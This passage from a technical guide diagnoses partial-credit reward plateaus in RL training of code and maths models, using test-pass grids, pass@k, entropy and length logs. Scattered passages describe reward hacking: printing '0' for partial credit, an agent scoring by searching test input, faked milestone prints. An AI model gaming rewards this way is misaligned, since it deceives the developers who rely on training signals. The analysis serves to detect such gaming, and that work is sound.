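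| GPT-5.4, pass rate hidden | 215 | 34.4% | 26.6% |

They conclude that neither finding depends on the judge or the wording, which holds for the existence of the problem but not for its size. The headline 57.4% is the highest of the eight results, and GPT-5.4 never gave more than 26.6%. Changing the judge or its prompt halfway through a run could cause a large change in the attempt rate that has nothing to do with the policy. Both should stay fixed for the whole run, and if either must change, the old rollouts need new labels.

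These labels also don't measure attempts directly. The scheme classes a brute-force program as on the wrong track, but the rule above counts it as a genuine attempt. An attempt rate would count incomplete solutions and test-fitted heuristics as non-attempts, and most of the other categories as attempts. Li and colleagues labelled a single checkpoint, so their study can't show whether the mix of categories changed during training.

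Judge errors matter most when attempts are rare. Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of safe programs for attempts and 10% of failed attempts for safe programs, while the tests identify the full solutions.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True attempt rate | 50% | 5% |
| Attempt rate according to the judge | 50% | 14% |
| True success per attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Success per attempt according to the judge | 10% | 3.6% |

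At the late checkpoint, most of the "attempts" are mislabelled safe programs. The apparent success per attempt has dropped by almost two thirds, which makes a settled policy look as if it is losing its ability. A few hundred hand-labelled rollouts give estimates of the two error rates. If the judge mislabels a share $e$ of safe programs and a share $d$ of attempts, then

$$a \approx \frac{a_{\text{judge}} - e}{1 - d - e}$$

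The correction gives $(0.14 - 0.10)/0.80 = 5\%$ here, which is the true rate. It becomes unreliable when the true attempt rate is much smaller than $e$, because a small error in $e$ then causes a large relative error in the estimate.

### A matrix of rollouts and tests

Code problems allow a check that takes less compute because it needs no judge. The results for one problem form a grid with a row for each rollout and a column for each test, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure. The average of a row is that rollout's partial reward, and the average of a column is that test's pass rate. The mean reward is the average of the pass rates, so changes in the pass rates show which tests a rise in reward came from.

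In the ten-test example, assume that the 2 tests a broken attempt still passes are among the 6 that the safe program passes. As the attempt rate falls from 50% to 5%, the columns change as follows.

| Tests | Which programs pass them | Pass rate at 50% attempts | Pass rate at 5% attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 simplest | All | 100% | 100% |
| 4 other simple tests | Safe programs and full solutions | 55% | 95.5% |
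| 4 hard tests | Full solutions only | 5% | 0.5% |
| All 10 (mean reward) | | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The entire gain comes from four simple tests, while pass rates on the hard tests fall. A test that rollouts used to pass but no longer do is fairly good evidence of settling, since the policy had the ability earlier in the run.

Most tests in common training sets are easy. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a test easy if more than 80% of the programs sampled for the problem pass it. For Qwen3-8B before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy in 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of competition problems, and in 58% and 57% of the problems in two similar sets, CodeContests and PrimeIntellect. Many tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training. It is therefore better to sort tests into easy and hard only once, using the base model, so that tests don't move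 from the hard group to the easy group as training proceeds.

Wang and colleagues use a made-up example to show what this does to the reward. A problem has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 95% and 10 hard tests with a pass rate of 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, so its pass rate is 90/110, or 82%. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, so its pass rate is 50%. The group average is $(95 + 2)/110$, or 88%, so the update lowers the probability of both programs, but B's advantage is six times as negative as A's.

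Suppose training then raises the pass rate on the easy tests from 80% to 95% while the pass rate on the hard tests drops from 20% to 5%. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.87. A policy that passed every easy test and no hard test would score 0.91.

Giving hard tests more weight doesn't necessarily help. VeRPO, a method from Wang and colleagues, weights each test by $e^{-2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is its pass rate, so a hard test counts about 4.5 times as much as an easy one. With these weights alone, A still scores higher than B, 13.5 to 10.85, because there are so many easy tests. VeRPO also divides each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. The 100 easy tests then together count about as much as one, and B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135.

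The example assumes that B is closer to a solution, but a reader of the code might disagree because B also fails half of the easy tests. Training results give the idea some support. In runs where the model could write up to four versions of its program, rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed gave 29.4% on Codeforces problems, compared with 31.6% for an all-or-nothing reward. VeRPO's reweighted partial reward gave 37.6% alone and 40.4% combined with an all-or-nothing reward. On HumanEval-Plus, a much easier benchmark, the plain fraction did slightly better than the all-or-nothing reward, so it doesn't always hurt results.

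The grid is an imperfect measure of attempts. In the ten-test example, a failed attempt never passes a hard test, so the hard columns only repeat the full-solution rate. They add information when failed attempts can pass some hard tests, as program B does. A pass also doesn't prove an attempt, because a program that prints "0" passes every test whose answer is 0. A column with no passes may belong to a faulty test. Adding a trusted reference solution as an extra row checks for this, since a test that the reference also fails is probably wrong.

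### Rewards that need no attempt

Some reward schemes give credit for stages that a program can reach without trying to solve the problem. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter code model with such a reward.

| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

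A program that prints "0" gets a score of at least 0.6. This score counts for 60% of the total reward, and the other 40% comes from a security scan that a one-line program passes easily, so printing "0" gets a total reward of at least 0.76 out of 1.

The break-even success rate is therefore high. Suppose half of all failed attempts crash and earn 0.2, while the rest print something and earn 0.6. Ignoring credit for individual tests, printing "0" then earns more on average than attempting a solution if attempts succeed less than a third of the time. With the Lua reward of 0.2 for any program that ran, the threshold was 11%, again assuming half of failed attempts crash.

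It is unknown whether the model exploited this scheme. Sijwali and Saha evaluated each version of the model on 20 problems, and the best one passed at least one test on only one problem. It also wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20, up from 9 before reinforcement learning. These numbers are too small to show either progress or gaming. Their reason for the scheme is sound, though. A program that computes the right value but doesn't print it is close to correct, and an all-or-nothing reward gives it the same score as a syntax error. A safer version would give less reward for output alone and more for passing tests.

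The agents in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* also earn credit for printed messages, and here partial credit helped. A failed run starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each stage it completes, so an agent that completed all five stages without a valid submission would get about −9.5. A valid submission receives its real score, generally between −1 and 1. The stage credit is enough to rank failed programs against each other but far too small to rival the reward for a valid submission. With it, average task scores rose faster in training, and fewer runs failed to produce any valid submission.

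In the paper, a frozen copy of the original model inserts the milestone print statements into the agent's code. If the agent wrote them itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

This protects the milestones but not the final score. In one task, where the goal was to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, an agent trained without the milestone credit used no machine learning. It wrote out the scoring formula and searched the test input for the phrase that scored best. Its submissions were valid, so counting submissions would have put the attempt rate near 100%.

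In maths, the equivalent is repetition. Clay and colleagues warn that policies trained on step-by-step credit often repeat early steps that earn it, which is why their reward penalised loops. A long solution full of correct steps can look like an attempt without making progress. The test is whether the last third of the text contains any step that the first third doesn't.

### Histograms of failure types

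The sandbox that runs the tests already records how each program failed, so logging a histogram of failure types takes almost no extra work. Sijwali and Saha tallied failures on competition problems before designing their reward. About 60% of the failed programs produced wrong output, 25% produced no output, 8% timed out, 5% crashed and 2% had memory errors.

Tracking the histogram of failure types over training is more informative than a single tally. If ambitious programs tend to crash or time out and safe programs tend to return wrong answers on hard inputs, then wrong answers replace crashes and timeouts as the attempt rate falls, even if the full-solution rate stays flat.

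Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, show how much a flat solve rate can hide. They trained copies of the same model on competitive programming problems, each with an all-or-nothing reward based on a different set of tests. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest required it to pass every test. They then evaluated each copy on the full tests of LiveCodeBench, running each program on the tests from smallest input to largest and stopping at the first failure.

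With a 32-billion-parameter model and three random seeds per setting, they got these results after 6,000 steps:

| Tests used in training | Solved, whole benchmark | Too slow or too much memory, hard problems | Wrong answer or crash, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 61.7% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 61.6% | 8.7% | 49.0% |

The solve rates are practically identical, but the looser reward produced twice as many programs that ran out of time or memory, and the stricter one produced many more wrong answers. The gap between the settings is several times the spread between seeds. After 400 steps all the copies looked alike, but by step 3,600 they had separated in order of strictness.

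These runs didn't use partial credit, so they aren't an example of a partial-credit plateau. Both kinds of failure can also come from real attempts, such as a slow program that would eventually give the right answer or a fast one with a bug, so a histogram can change a lot while the attempt rate stays the same. The histogram is useful for choosing which rollouts to read next.

The labels are imperfect. Zheng and colleagues allowed 100 times the time budget and reran the programs that had exceeded their limits. Depending on the setting, 16% to 40% of these programs passed every test. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the logic was correct in those that still hit a limit or crashed the sandbox. In total, 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures turned out to be wrong programs whose bugs the time limit had hidden.

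The trade-off between the two kinds of failure survived this relabelling, but the error rate differed between policies. Among the models that could call a Python tool, 5.0% of the time and memory failures were really wrong programs under the loosest reward and 22.5% under the strictest. The error rate could also change during training, and the histogram would then drift partly because the labels had become less accurate. Rerunning a sample of timed-out programs with a longer limit at each checkpoint would measure that change in accuracy.

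## Measuring diversity with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one full solution in k rollouts. It needs only the test results, whereas counting attempts takes a human reader or a judge model. A policy that still tries whole problems in varied ways should solve many of them at least once in k rollouts, even if it solves each one rarely, while a policy that has moved to safe partial answers should solve few.

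### The estimator

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample k rollouts per problem and check whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. The standard method samples a larger number n, counts the full solutions c, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose 1 of 16 rollouts is a full solution and k is 4. Of the 1,820 sets of four rollouts, 1,365, or 75%, leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 25%. The score for a set of problems is the average of the estimates for each problem.

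The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all k rollouts in a given set fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The fraction averages over all such sets, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$. A common shortcut substitutes the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this underestimates pass@k on average whenever k is above 1. In the example, the shortcut gives 23%.

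The formula requires independent rollouts for the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use n for the number of test cases run on a single program. Pooling rollouts from different problems is also a mistake, because successes usually cluster on a few problems and the pooled rate then overestimates pass@k.

### Choosing n and k

The estimator needs n to be at least k. For any larger k, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, researchers have to extrapolate. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses 20 rollouts per problem for checks during training and 128 for thorough evaluations, which is a reasonable division. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that software can check.)

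When n equals k, each problem's estimate is 100% if any rollout succeeded and 0% otherwise. A larger n reduces this noise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case noise and concludes that n between 2k and 4k is enough. On the 974 short Python problems in MBPP, the 95% margin is then at most ±2.0 points for n = 2k and ±1.4 for n = 4k, compared with about ±3.1 for n = k. A set of 105 problems, like the one in the Lua experiment, has margins of roughly ±9.6 points for n = k and ±4.2 for n = 4k. These margins cover only the randomness of sampling rollouts, and two training runs with different random seeds can differ by more.

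The value of k determines which problems the score responds to. A problem with solve rate $p$ has an even chance of at least one success after about $0.7/p$ rollouts, so pass@16 is most sensitive to problems with solve rates near 4%, and pass@256 to those near 0.3%. The size of the rollout group is a good first choice for k. With groups of 16, pass@16 is the share of groups that contain a full solution, so the training log already contains an estimate.

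In maths, a very large k also gives a model more chances to pass by lucky guessing, because the check looks only at the final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to school-level word problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains few of the successes on these problems. Lucky guesses are even rarer in code, provided the tests are good.

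### Why the curve says more than pass@1

Pass@1 is the full-solution rate $F$. For a single problem, pass@k equals $1-(1-F)^k$, so it adds no information beyond pass@1. The table gives pass@k for the ten-test example with $p = 0.1$, before and after the attempt rate falls.

| Attempt rate | Mean reward | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
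| 5% | 0.58 | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 27% | 72% |

A fall in pass@16 from 56% to 8% is easier to see on a chart than a fall in pass@1 from 5% to 0.5%, but both are computed from the same rollouts. A very large k can obscure the fall, as the last column shows. The policy has almost stopped attempting the problem, yet 72% of sets of 256 rollouts still contain at least one solution.

The pass@k curve is more informative over many problems, because policies with the same pass@1 can have different curves. A policy that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others scores 10% at every k. A policy that solves each problem on a tenth of its attempts also has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@16 is 81%.

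Pass@k can also rise at small k while falling at large k. Suppose training raises the solve rate on the easy half of the problems from 50% to 80% and lowers it on the hard half from 5% to 0.5%. Pass@1 rises from 27.5% to about 40%, so the run looks healthy on that metric alone, but pass@16 falls from 78% to 54%.

### A controlled comparison of the two rewards

The best evidence on whether partial credit lowers pass@k comes from Li and colleagues, who compared paired runs that differed only in the reward. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The training set had 3,521 programming problems and the test set had 403. They sampled 16 rollouts per test problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems that a model solved at least once.

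| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the first row, the pass-rate reward gained 0.3 points at pass@1 but lost 0.6 at pass@4, 1.2 at pass@8 and 2.0 at pass@16. The loss also grew with k in the RLOO and Qwen2.5 rows, but they started with a tiny loss at pass@1. Qwen3-4B lost about 2 points at both pass@1 and pass@16, which looks like generally worse training rather than a loss of diversity.

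The pass-rate reward lost seven of the eight comparisons at pass@16 and tied one, so it was never ahead, even when the two benchmarks in the test set are scored separately. But the differences are small, and Li and colleagues report no repeat runs. For the first row, they also list which test problems each run solved. Only the all-or-nothing run solved fifteen of the problems, and only the pass-rate run solved another eight. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

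The two runs agreed on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97 problems, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45. This is good evidence that neither reward made a large set of new problems solvable. It is weaker evidence that the policies were alike, because a problem counts as solved whether a policy solves it in one of 16 tries or in all of them.

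The variant that switched to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 steps reached a pass@16 of 57.8%, about the same as the control. Giving more weight to harder tests did not help, and pass@16 was 55.3%. So any breadth lost under the pass-rate reward seems to be recoverable, at least in a run that never reached a real plateau. A Stanford course report on dense rewards for an arithmetic puzzle found a similar pattern, with pass@1 up and pass@16 slightly down, but this is weak evidence because the drop was small and the work was a course project.

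### Pass@k can shrink without partial credit

Yue and colleagues found that pass@k also falls with all-or-nothing rewards, so a fall is not a strong sign of settling. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

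They also followed one run over time, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 competition maths problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

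The results on code were similar. Yue and colleagues list outcomes for 50 LiveCodeBench problems, of which the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. After training, the model no longer solved four of those 23, but it solved one new problem. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

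Several later papers dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems and finds that some initially unsolvable ones do become solvable. This doesn't show in the average because more problems leave the solved set than enter it, so the two groups should be counted separately. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with no successes in 256 tries can still have a true success rate of about 1%.

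It also matters when in training pass@k is measured. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained the GURU models on six kinds of reasoning problem with all-or-nothing rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose during the first 160 steps while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply, and then both rose slowly. This fits the argument in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) that early training can narrow the range of problems a model solves and prolonged training can widen it again.

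Yue and colleagues saw no such recovery by step 450, but each of their steps used only 1,024 rollouts, compared with 8,192 for GURU. Their whole run used about a third as many rollouts as GURU's first phase. They also went through their 2,000 training problems nearly 29 times, while GURU's first phase was a single pass over 92,000 problems. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The result also depends on the model and the task. On AIME, a hard maths competition, the smaller GURU model fell behind its base model beyond k = 64, but the 32-billion-parameter one stayed ahead at every k tested. On logic-grid puzzles, both beat their base models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-Small-24B on hard maths problems with a reward of 1 or 0. The gap between its pass@1 and pass@8 widened during training, and the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points above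 the base model up to k = 128. Some of the models that Yue and colleagues found to fall behind came from the same SimpleRL-Zoo collection, so the training recipe alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### What a control run adds

Since ordinary training can lower pass@k, a fall in one run with partial credit is weak evidence that the reward caused it. A control run with the same model, data and settings but an all-or-nothing reward shows how much narrowing to expect without partial credit. Suppose the base model's pass@16 is 60%, the control run ends at 57% and the partial-credit run at 40%. About 3 points of the fall are then ordinary narrowing, and the other 17 come from the reward or from differences between seeds. Li and colleagues' table shows that the pass-rate runs ended slightly lower, but it has no scores for the base models, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of run narrowed.

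The two runs should be compared at similar values of pass@1 as well as at the same step. Partial credit often speeds up early learning, and pass@256 in the run by Yue and colleagues fell as pass@1 rose. A partial-credit run can therefore have a lower pass@k because it has learned faster. That doesn't explain the first row of Li and colleagues' table, where the two pass@1 scores are almost equal.

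On the hardest problems, the control run may learn almost nothing because few of its groups contain a success. Its pass@k then stays close to the base model's and is a useful reference. If the partial-credit run's pass@k drops well below both, the reward has probably moved the policy away from full solutions it could already produce. If all three score zero, the comparison is uninformative, and a test of reach is needed first, such as the base model's pass@128. A low pass@k relative to the control doesn't distinguish a settled policy from one that games the tests, because both give up full solutions.

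### Test outcomes and algorithms

Pass@k counts only full solutions, so it can't detect changes in diversity among failures. The grid of rollouts and tests can show these changes, because each rollout's row is a pattern of passes and failures. The probability that two random rollouts have the same pattern is a simple measure of how alike the rollouts are. In the ten-test example with $p = 0.1$, there are three patterns: safe programs, failed attempts and full solutions. Two random rollouts match 46% of the time when the attempt rate is 50%, and 90% of the time when it is 5%.

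The number of distinct pass/fail patterns in a group is useful before the policy has produced any full solution, but it is a coarse measure. All programs that crash on every test have the same pattern, whatever their bugs. The number of distinct pass rates is coarser still, because two programs that pass different sets of six tests have the same pass rate.

Varied outcomes also don't guarantee useful learning. In Li and colleagues' pass-rate run, 77.5% of the groups that contributed to the update had three or more distinct pass rates. The researchers then took groups without a full solution, applied one small update from each, and measured the change in the probability of a known correct program. The probability barely changed, because some rollouts raised it, others lowered it, and the effects largely cancelled. It rose noticeably more when the group also included a rewritten version of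 the correct program.

Counting distinct algorithms measures diversity better than comparing program text, because ten programs that all sort the input and choose greedily use the same idea even if they share little text. A judge model can group programs by method, though it is prone to the same errors as when it labels attempts. A policy that has settled would be expected to use fewer methods over time, while one facing a problem beyond its ability might try many and fail with all of them. No study covered here tracks this count through a run with partial credit, so the expectation is untested.

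### Token entropy

Most training code already logs token entropy. At each position the model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_v$, and the entropy is $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and large when many tokens are plausible. The logged value is an average over positions.

Entropy and pass@k often fall together. In the GURU run, entropy dropped quickly until about step 160, where the pass@k curve turned, and then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also found that a higher sampling temperature recovered some of the loss at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which on one benchmark meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@k.

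A fall in entropy is also ambiguous, since a policy that has learned the right method becomes more certain of its next token. High entropy can mislead as well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained agents on puzzles, navigation and maths, and describe a failure they call template collapse. The agent's reasoning varies from one rollout to the next but stops depending on the problem. They split the total variety of the reasoning text $Z$ into two parts:

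$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is everything the agent has seen before it reasons. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among rollouts for the same input, which entropy logs track. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much you can infer about the input from the reasoning $Z$. If the agent writes the same kinds of boilerplate for every problem, $I(X;Z)$ is near zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ can stay high.

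To estimate the mutual information, they calculate how likely the model would be to write a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. The reasoning counts as a match if the prompt it was written for gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, boilerplate would match by chance only 1.6% of the time. In their runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the match rate fell early, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

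Across runs with different settings, the best version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and one experiment showed the opposite relationship. On a box-pushing puzzle, training only on the best and worst rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

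Their explanation also doesn't apply to every run. They attribute template collapse to groups whose rollouts earn nearly equal rewards. The reward signal is then weak, so extra training terms that keep the policy random or close to its starting point dominate. Li and colleagues used no such terms, so this mechanism shouldn't operate in their runs.

On a partial-credit plateau, mutual information would probably be most useful for detecting gaming, because a policy that prints "0" for every problem writes nearly the same program each time. A policy that has settled on safe programs that handle the simple inputs still writes different programs for different problems, so its entropy and mutual information could both stay high while its pass@16 falls.

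## Reading trajectory length, truncation and turn counts

Most training code logs the average length of a rollout, so this is the easiest signal to collect. A program that handles only simple inputs is usually shorter than a full attempt, so rollouts should get shorter as a policy settles on writing such programs. But the average also falls when the policy improves by learning to finish before the length limit or to reach the same correct answers in fewer words.

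### What a falling average mixes together

Let $C$ be the token limit, $t$ the share of rollouts that hit it (the truncated share), and $S$ the average length of the rollouts that stop on their own. The average length is then

$$L = tC + (1-t)S$$

Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens. The table shows three ways for the average to drop from 4,000 to 3,000.

| | Average length | Truncated | Stopped length $S$ | Length of full solutions | Full-solution rate |
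|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 20% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| All rollouts now finish in time | 3,000 | 0% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Answers become concise | 3,000 | 20% | 1,750 | 1,750 | 40% |
| Rollouts give up early | 3,000 | 20% | 1,750 | 3,000 | 10% |

Zeng and colleagues logged $t$ and $S$ because they found that plain length was a poor indicator of how a model's reasoning was changing. $t$ and $S$ identify the rollouts that now finish in time, but distinguishing concise answers from early quitting also requires the length of the full solutions. That length should come from problems that both checkpoints solve, because if the policy stops solving the hard problems, which need long solutions, the average full solution gets shorter even though no answer has become more concise.

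All of these patterns occur in real runs. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), which trained a model to reason about code, average length fell while the mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 and the truncated share dropped to 5%. *DLER* (2025) compared two runs that normalised rewards differently. Answers got shorter in both, but one run kept losing accuracy on a maths competition while the other began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% ahead. They ended with roughly the same number of tokens, so the runs could not have been told apart by length alone.

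The same policy can also shorten its rollouts for both good and bad reasons. The search agents in *KARL* (2026) learned to run fewer searches after they had found everything they needed. On some questions, though, they quit when the reasoning became difficult. One question needed arithmetic on sports statistics, and the agent stopped after 13 searches without answering.

### What to log

The log should record each rollout's length, outcome and reason for stopping, and for agents also the number of turns and tool calls. *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford course report by Gupta, shows why these fields are useful. Gupta trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine three or four numbers into a target with arithmetic. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and a wrong answer in the required format received a reward of 0.1.

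| Outcome | Reward | Average length (tokens) | Share at the first step | Share at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 338 | 23% | 54% |
| Wrong, in the required format | 0.1 | 546 | 74% | 20% |
| No answer | 0 | 1,015 | 2% | 26% |

The typical length for each outcome hardly changed during training, so by these figures the overall average rose from about 500 tokens to about 560. A chart of average length would show this small rise but not the more than tenfold increase in rollouts with no answer.

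In the no-answer rollouts, the model was still trying combinations when it hit the token limit. Of these 2,735 rollouts, 97.7% ended within 5 tokens of the limit, and none ended with the model's own stop token. This ruled out Gupta's first interpretation, that the model was in effect saying "I don't know".

Agents have more ways to stop, including time-outs and test environment failures. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix bugs in software repositories using three existing coding-agent programs. It excluded time-outs and environment failures from the update, which removed 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts depending on the agent program, but kept rollouts that hit a turn or token limit, with their test results. In one diagnostic run, a task setup problem cut the validation reward from 0.556 to 0.150, a drop that could be mistaken for a worsening policy. Only 60 of 172 rollouts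 had reached the tests, and the setup problem was identified from the stopping reasons.

### A coding agent that stopped acting

Du and colleagues also describe a run in which the policy did collapse. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 449 tasks. The table compares averages over the first five and last five of the 29 logged steps.

| | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
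| Turns per trajectory | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Response length (tokens) | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |

Trajectory length fell by 81% and turns by 95%, so the average turn became almost four times as long. In a typical late rollout, the agent wrote one message containing its shell commands as text and never called a tool. Validation reward also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014. Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of rollouts between steps 17 and 28, so infrastructure was not the cause. A language model drafted this diagnosis from the logs, and the researchers checked each claim against the raw rollouts.

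The reward in this run was all-or-nothing, so it shows an agent that stopped acting and not a partial-credit plateau. On such a plateau the reward would have stayed up. Du and colleagues draw three warning signs from the run, and two of them carry over to partial credit because they don't depend on the reward:

- **Average turns approaching one.** Turns fell from 9.0 at step 17 to 1.0 at step 25. A settled agent may never get that low, since it can take ten turns to make a safe edit where a full fix takes forty. The useful comparison is with the same agent's turn count at the start of training.
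- **Disagreement between sampling and training.** The trainer recomputes the probability of every token that the model sampled, and the two sets of probabilities should match. Their agreement fell below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the researchers stopped the run. The logs can't show whether this contributed to the collapse or resulted from it.

The remaining sign is a batch in which no group has both successes and failures. With partial credit, the share of groups without a full solution replaces this sign.

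A turn count of one isn't enough to identify the cause either. In another of their runs, all 1,024 rollouts ended after a single turn because the tool-call parser was incompatible with the model. Reading a few rollouts is enough to distinguish this parser problem from a collapsed policy.

### Rollouts that run out of room

Truncation can make a policy settle for partial credit. A program cut off halfway usually can't run, so it earns nothing even under partial credit. In the ten-test example, suppose a full attempt that finishes succeeds 60% of the time. It earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ on average, more than the safe program's 0.6. If the length limit cuts off a share $u$ of full attempts but no safe programs, full attempts earn only $(1-u) \times 0.68$ on average, which drops below 0.6 once $u$ passes about 12%. The policy then earns more by writing the safe program, although it could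 solve the problem more often than not.

If the limit cuts off every rollout in a group before it reaches an answer, the group gives no signal about correctness, as *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) points out for maths.

Truncation also makes solvable problems look too hard for the model, so Qu and colleagues measured difficulty with a high length limit. They add that problems that look hard only because of a tight limit are often easy to learn in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. Truncation early in a run is therefore not a reason to drop a problem.

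The size of this effect varies. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the token limit from 1,024 to 5,120 cut the truncated share from 9.6% to 3.2% but hardly changed which problems counted as hard. The lists of hard problems at the two limits overlapped by 90%, compared with 88% for two separate evaluations at the same limit.

Penalising truncated rollouts can lead to more wrong answers. In one of Gupta's runs, a rollout with no answer earned −0.1 instead of 0. Compared with training without the penalty, the final share of rollouts with no answer was lower (14% vs 26%), but the share of wrong answers in the right format was higher (38% vs 20%) and the share of correct answers was lower (48% vs 54%). The penalty doubled the reward advantage of guessing over being truncated, from 0.1 to 0.2. This was a single run, and its 7.2-point loss in pass@1 is only a little larger than the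 5 points that Gupta treats as noise.

### Length that grows without better answers

Longer rollouts often accompany real progress. Zeng and colleagues saw DeepSeek-Math-7B go from about 300 tokens per answer to over 1,200 while its accuracy more than tripled. In most of their models, the stopped length (the average length of answers that ended before the token limit) rose steadily, and under 5% of outputs were truncated. The exception was Mistral-7B, where a high share of outputs were truncated and the stopped length fluctuated. Its outputs were gibberish in a mixture of languages, which was not visible in the plain length curve.

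A faulty reward can make responses longer or shorter, so the direction of a change in length is a poor guide to its cause. *NOVER* (2025) trained models without a checker, using a reward based on how probable the reference answer became after the model's reasoning. In runs with only this reward and a format reward, some policies produced increasingly long, garbled text. Others nearly stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the question's subject area. The paper attributes both failures to a mismatch between the reward and the changing policy.

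Verma's catalogue of training failures includes one, not caused by the reward, in which the median length climbs while correctness levels off, typically between steps 100 and 200. Verma attributes it to averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch. A correct rollout of 4,000 tokens then counts four times as much as a correct one of 1,000, so the policy learns to pad its answers. The remedy is to average within each rollout first and then across rollouts, with a hard length limit as a backstop. The early sign is a rise in tokens per correct answer. On a partial-credit plateau, that number can also rise because correct answers are becoming rarer, so it is best read alongside the full-solution rate.

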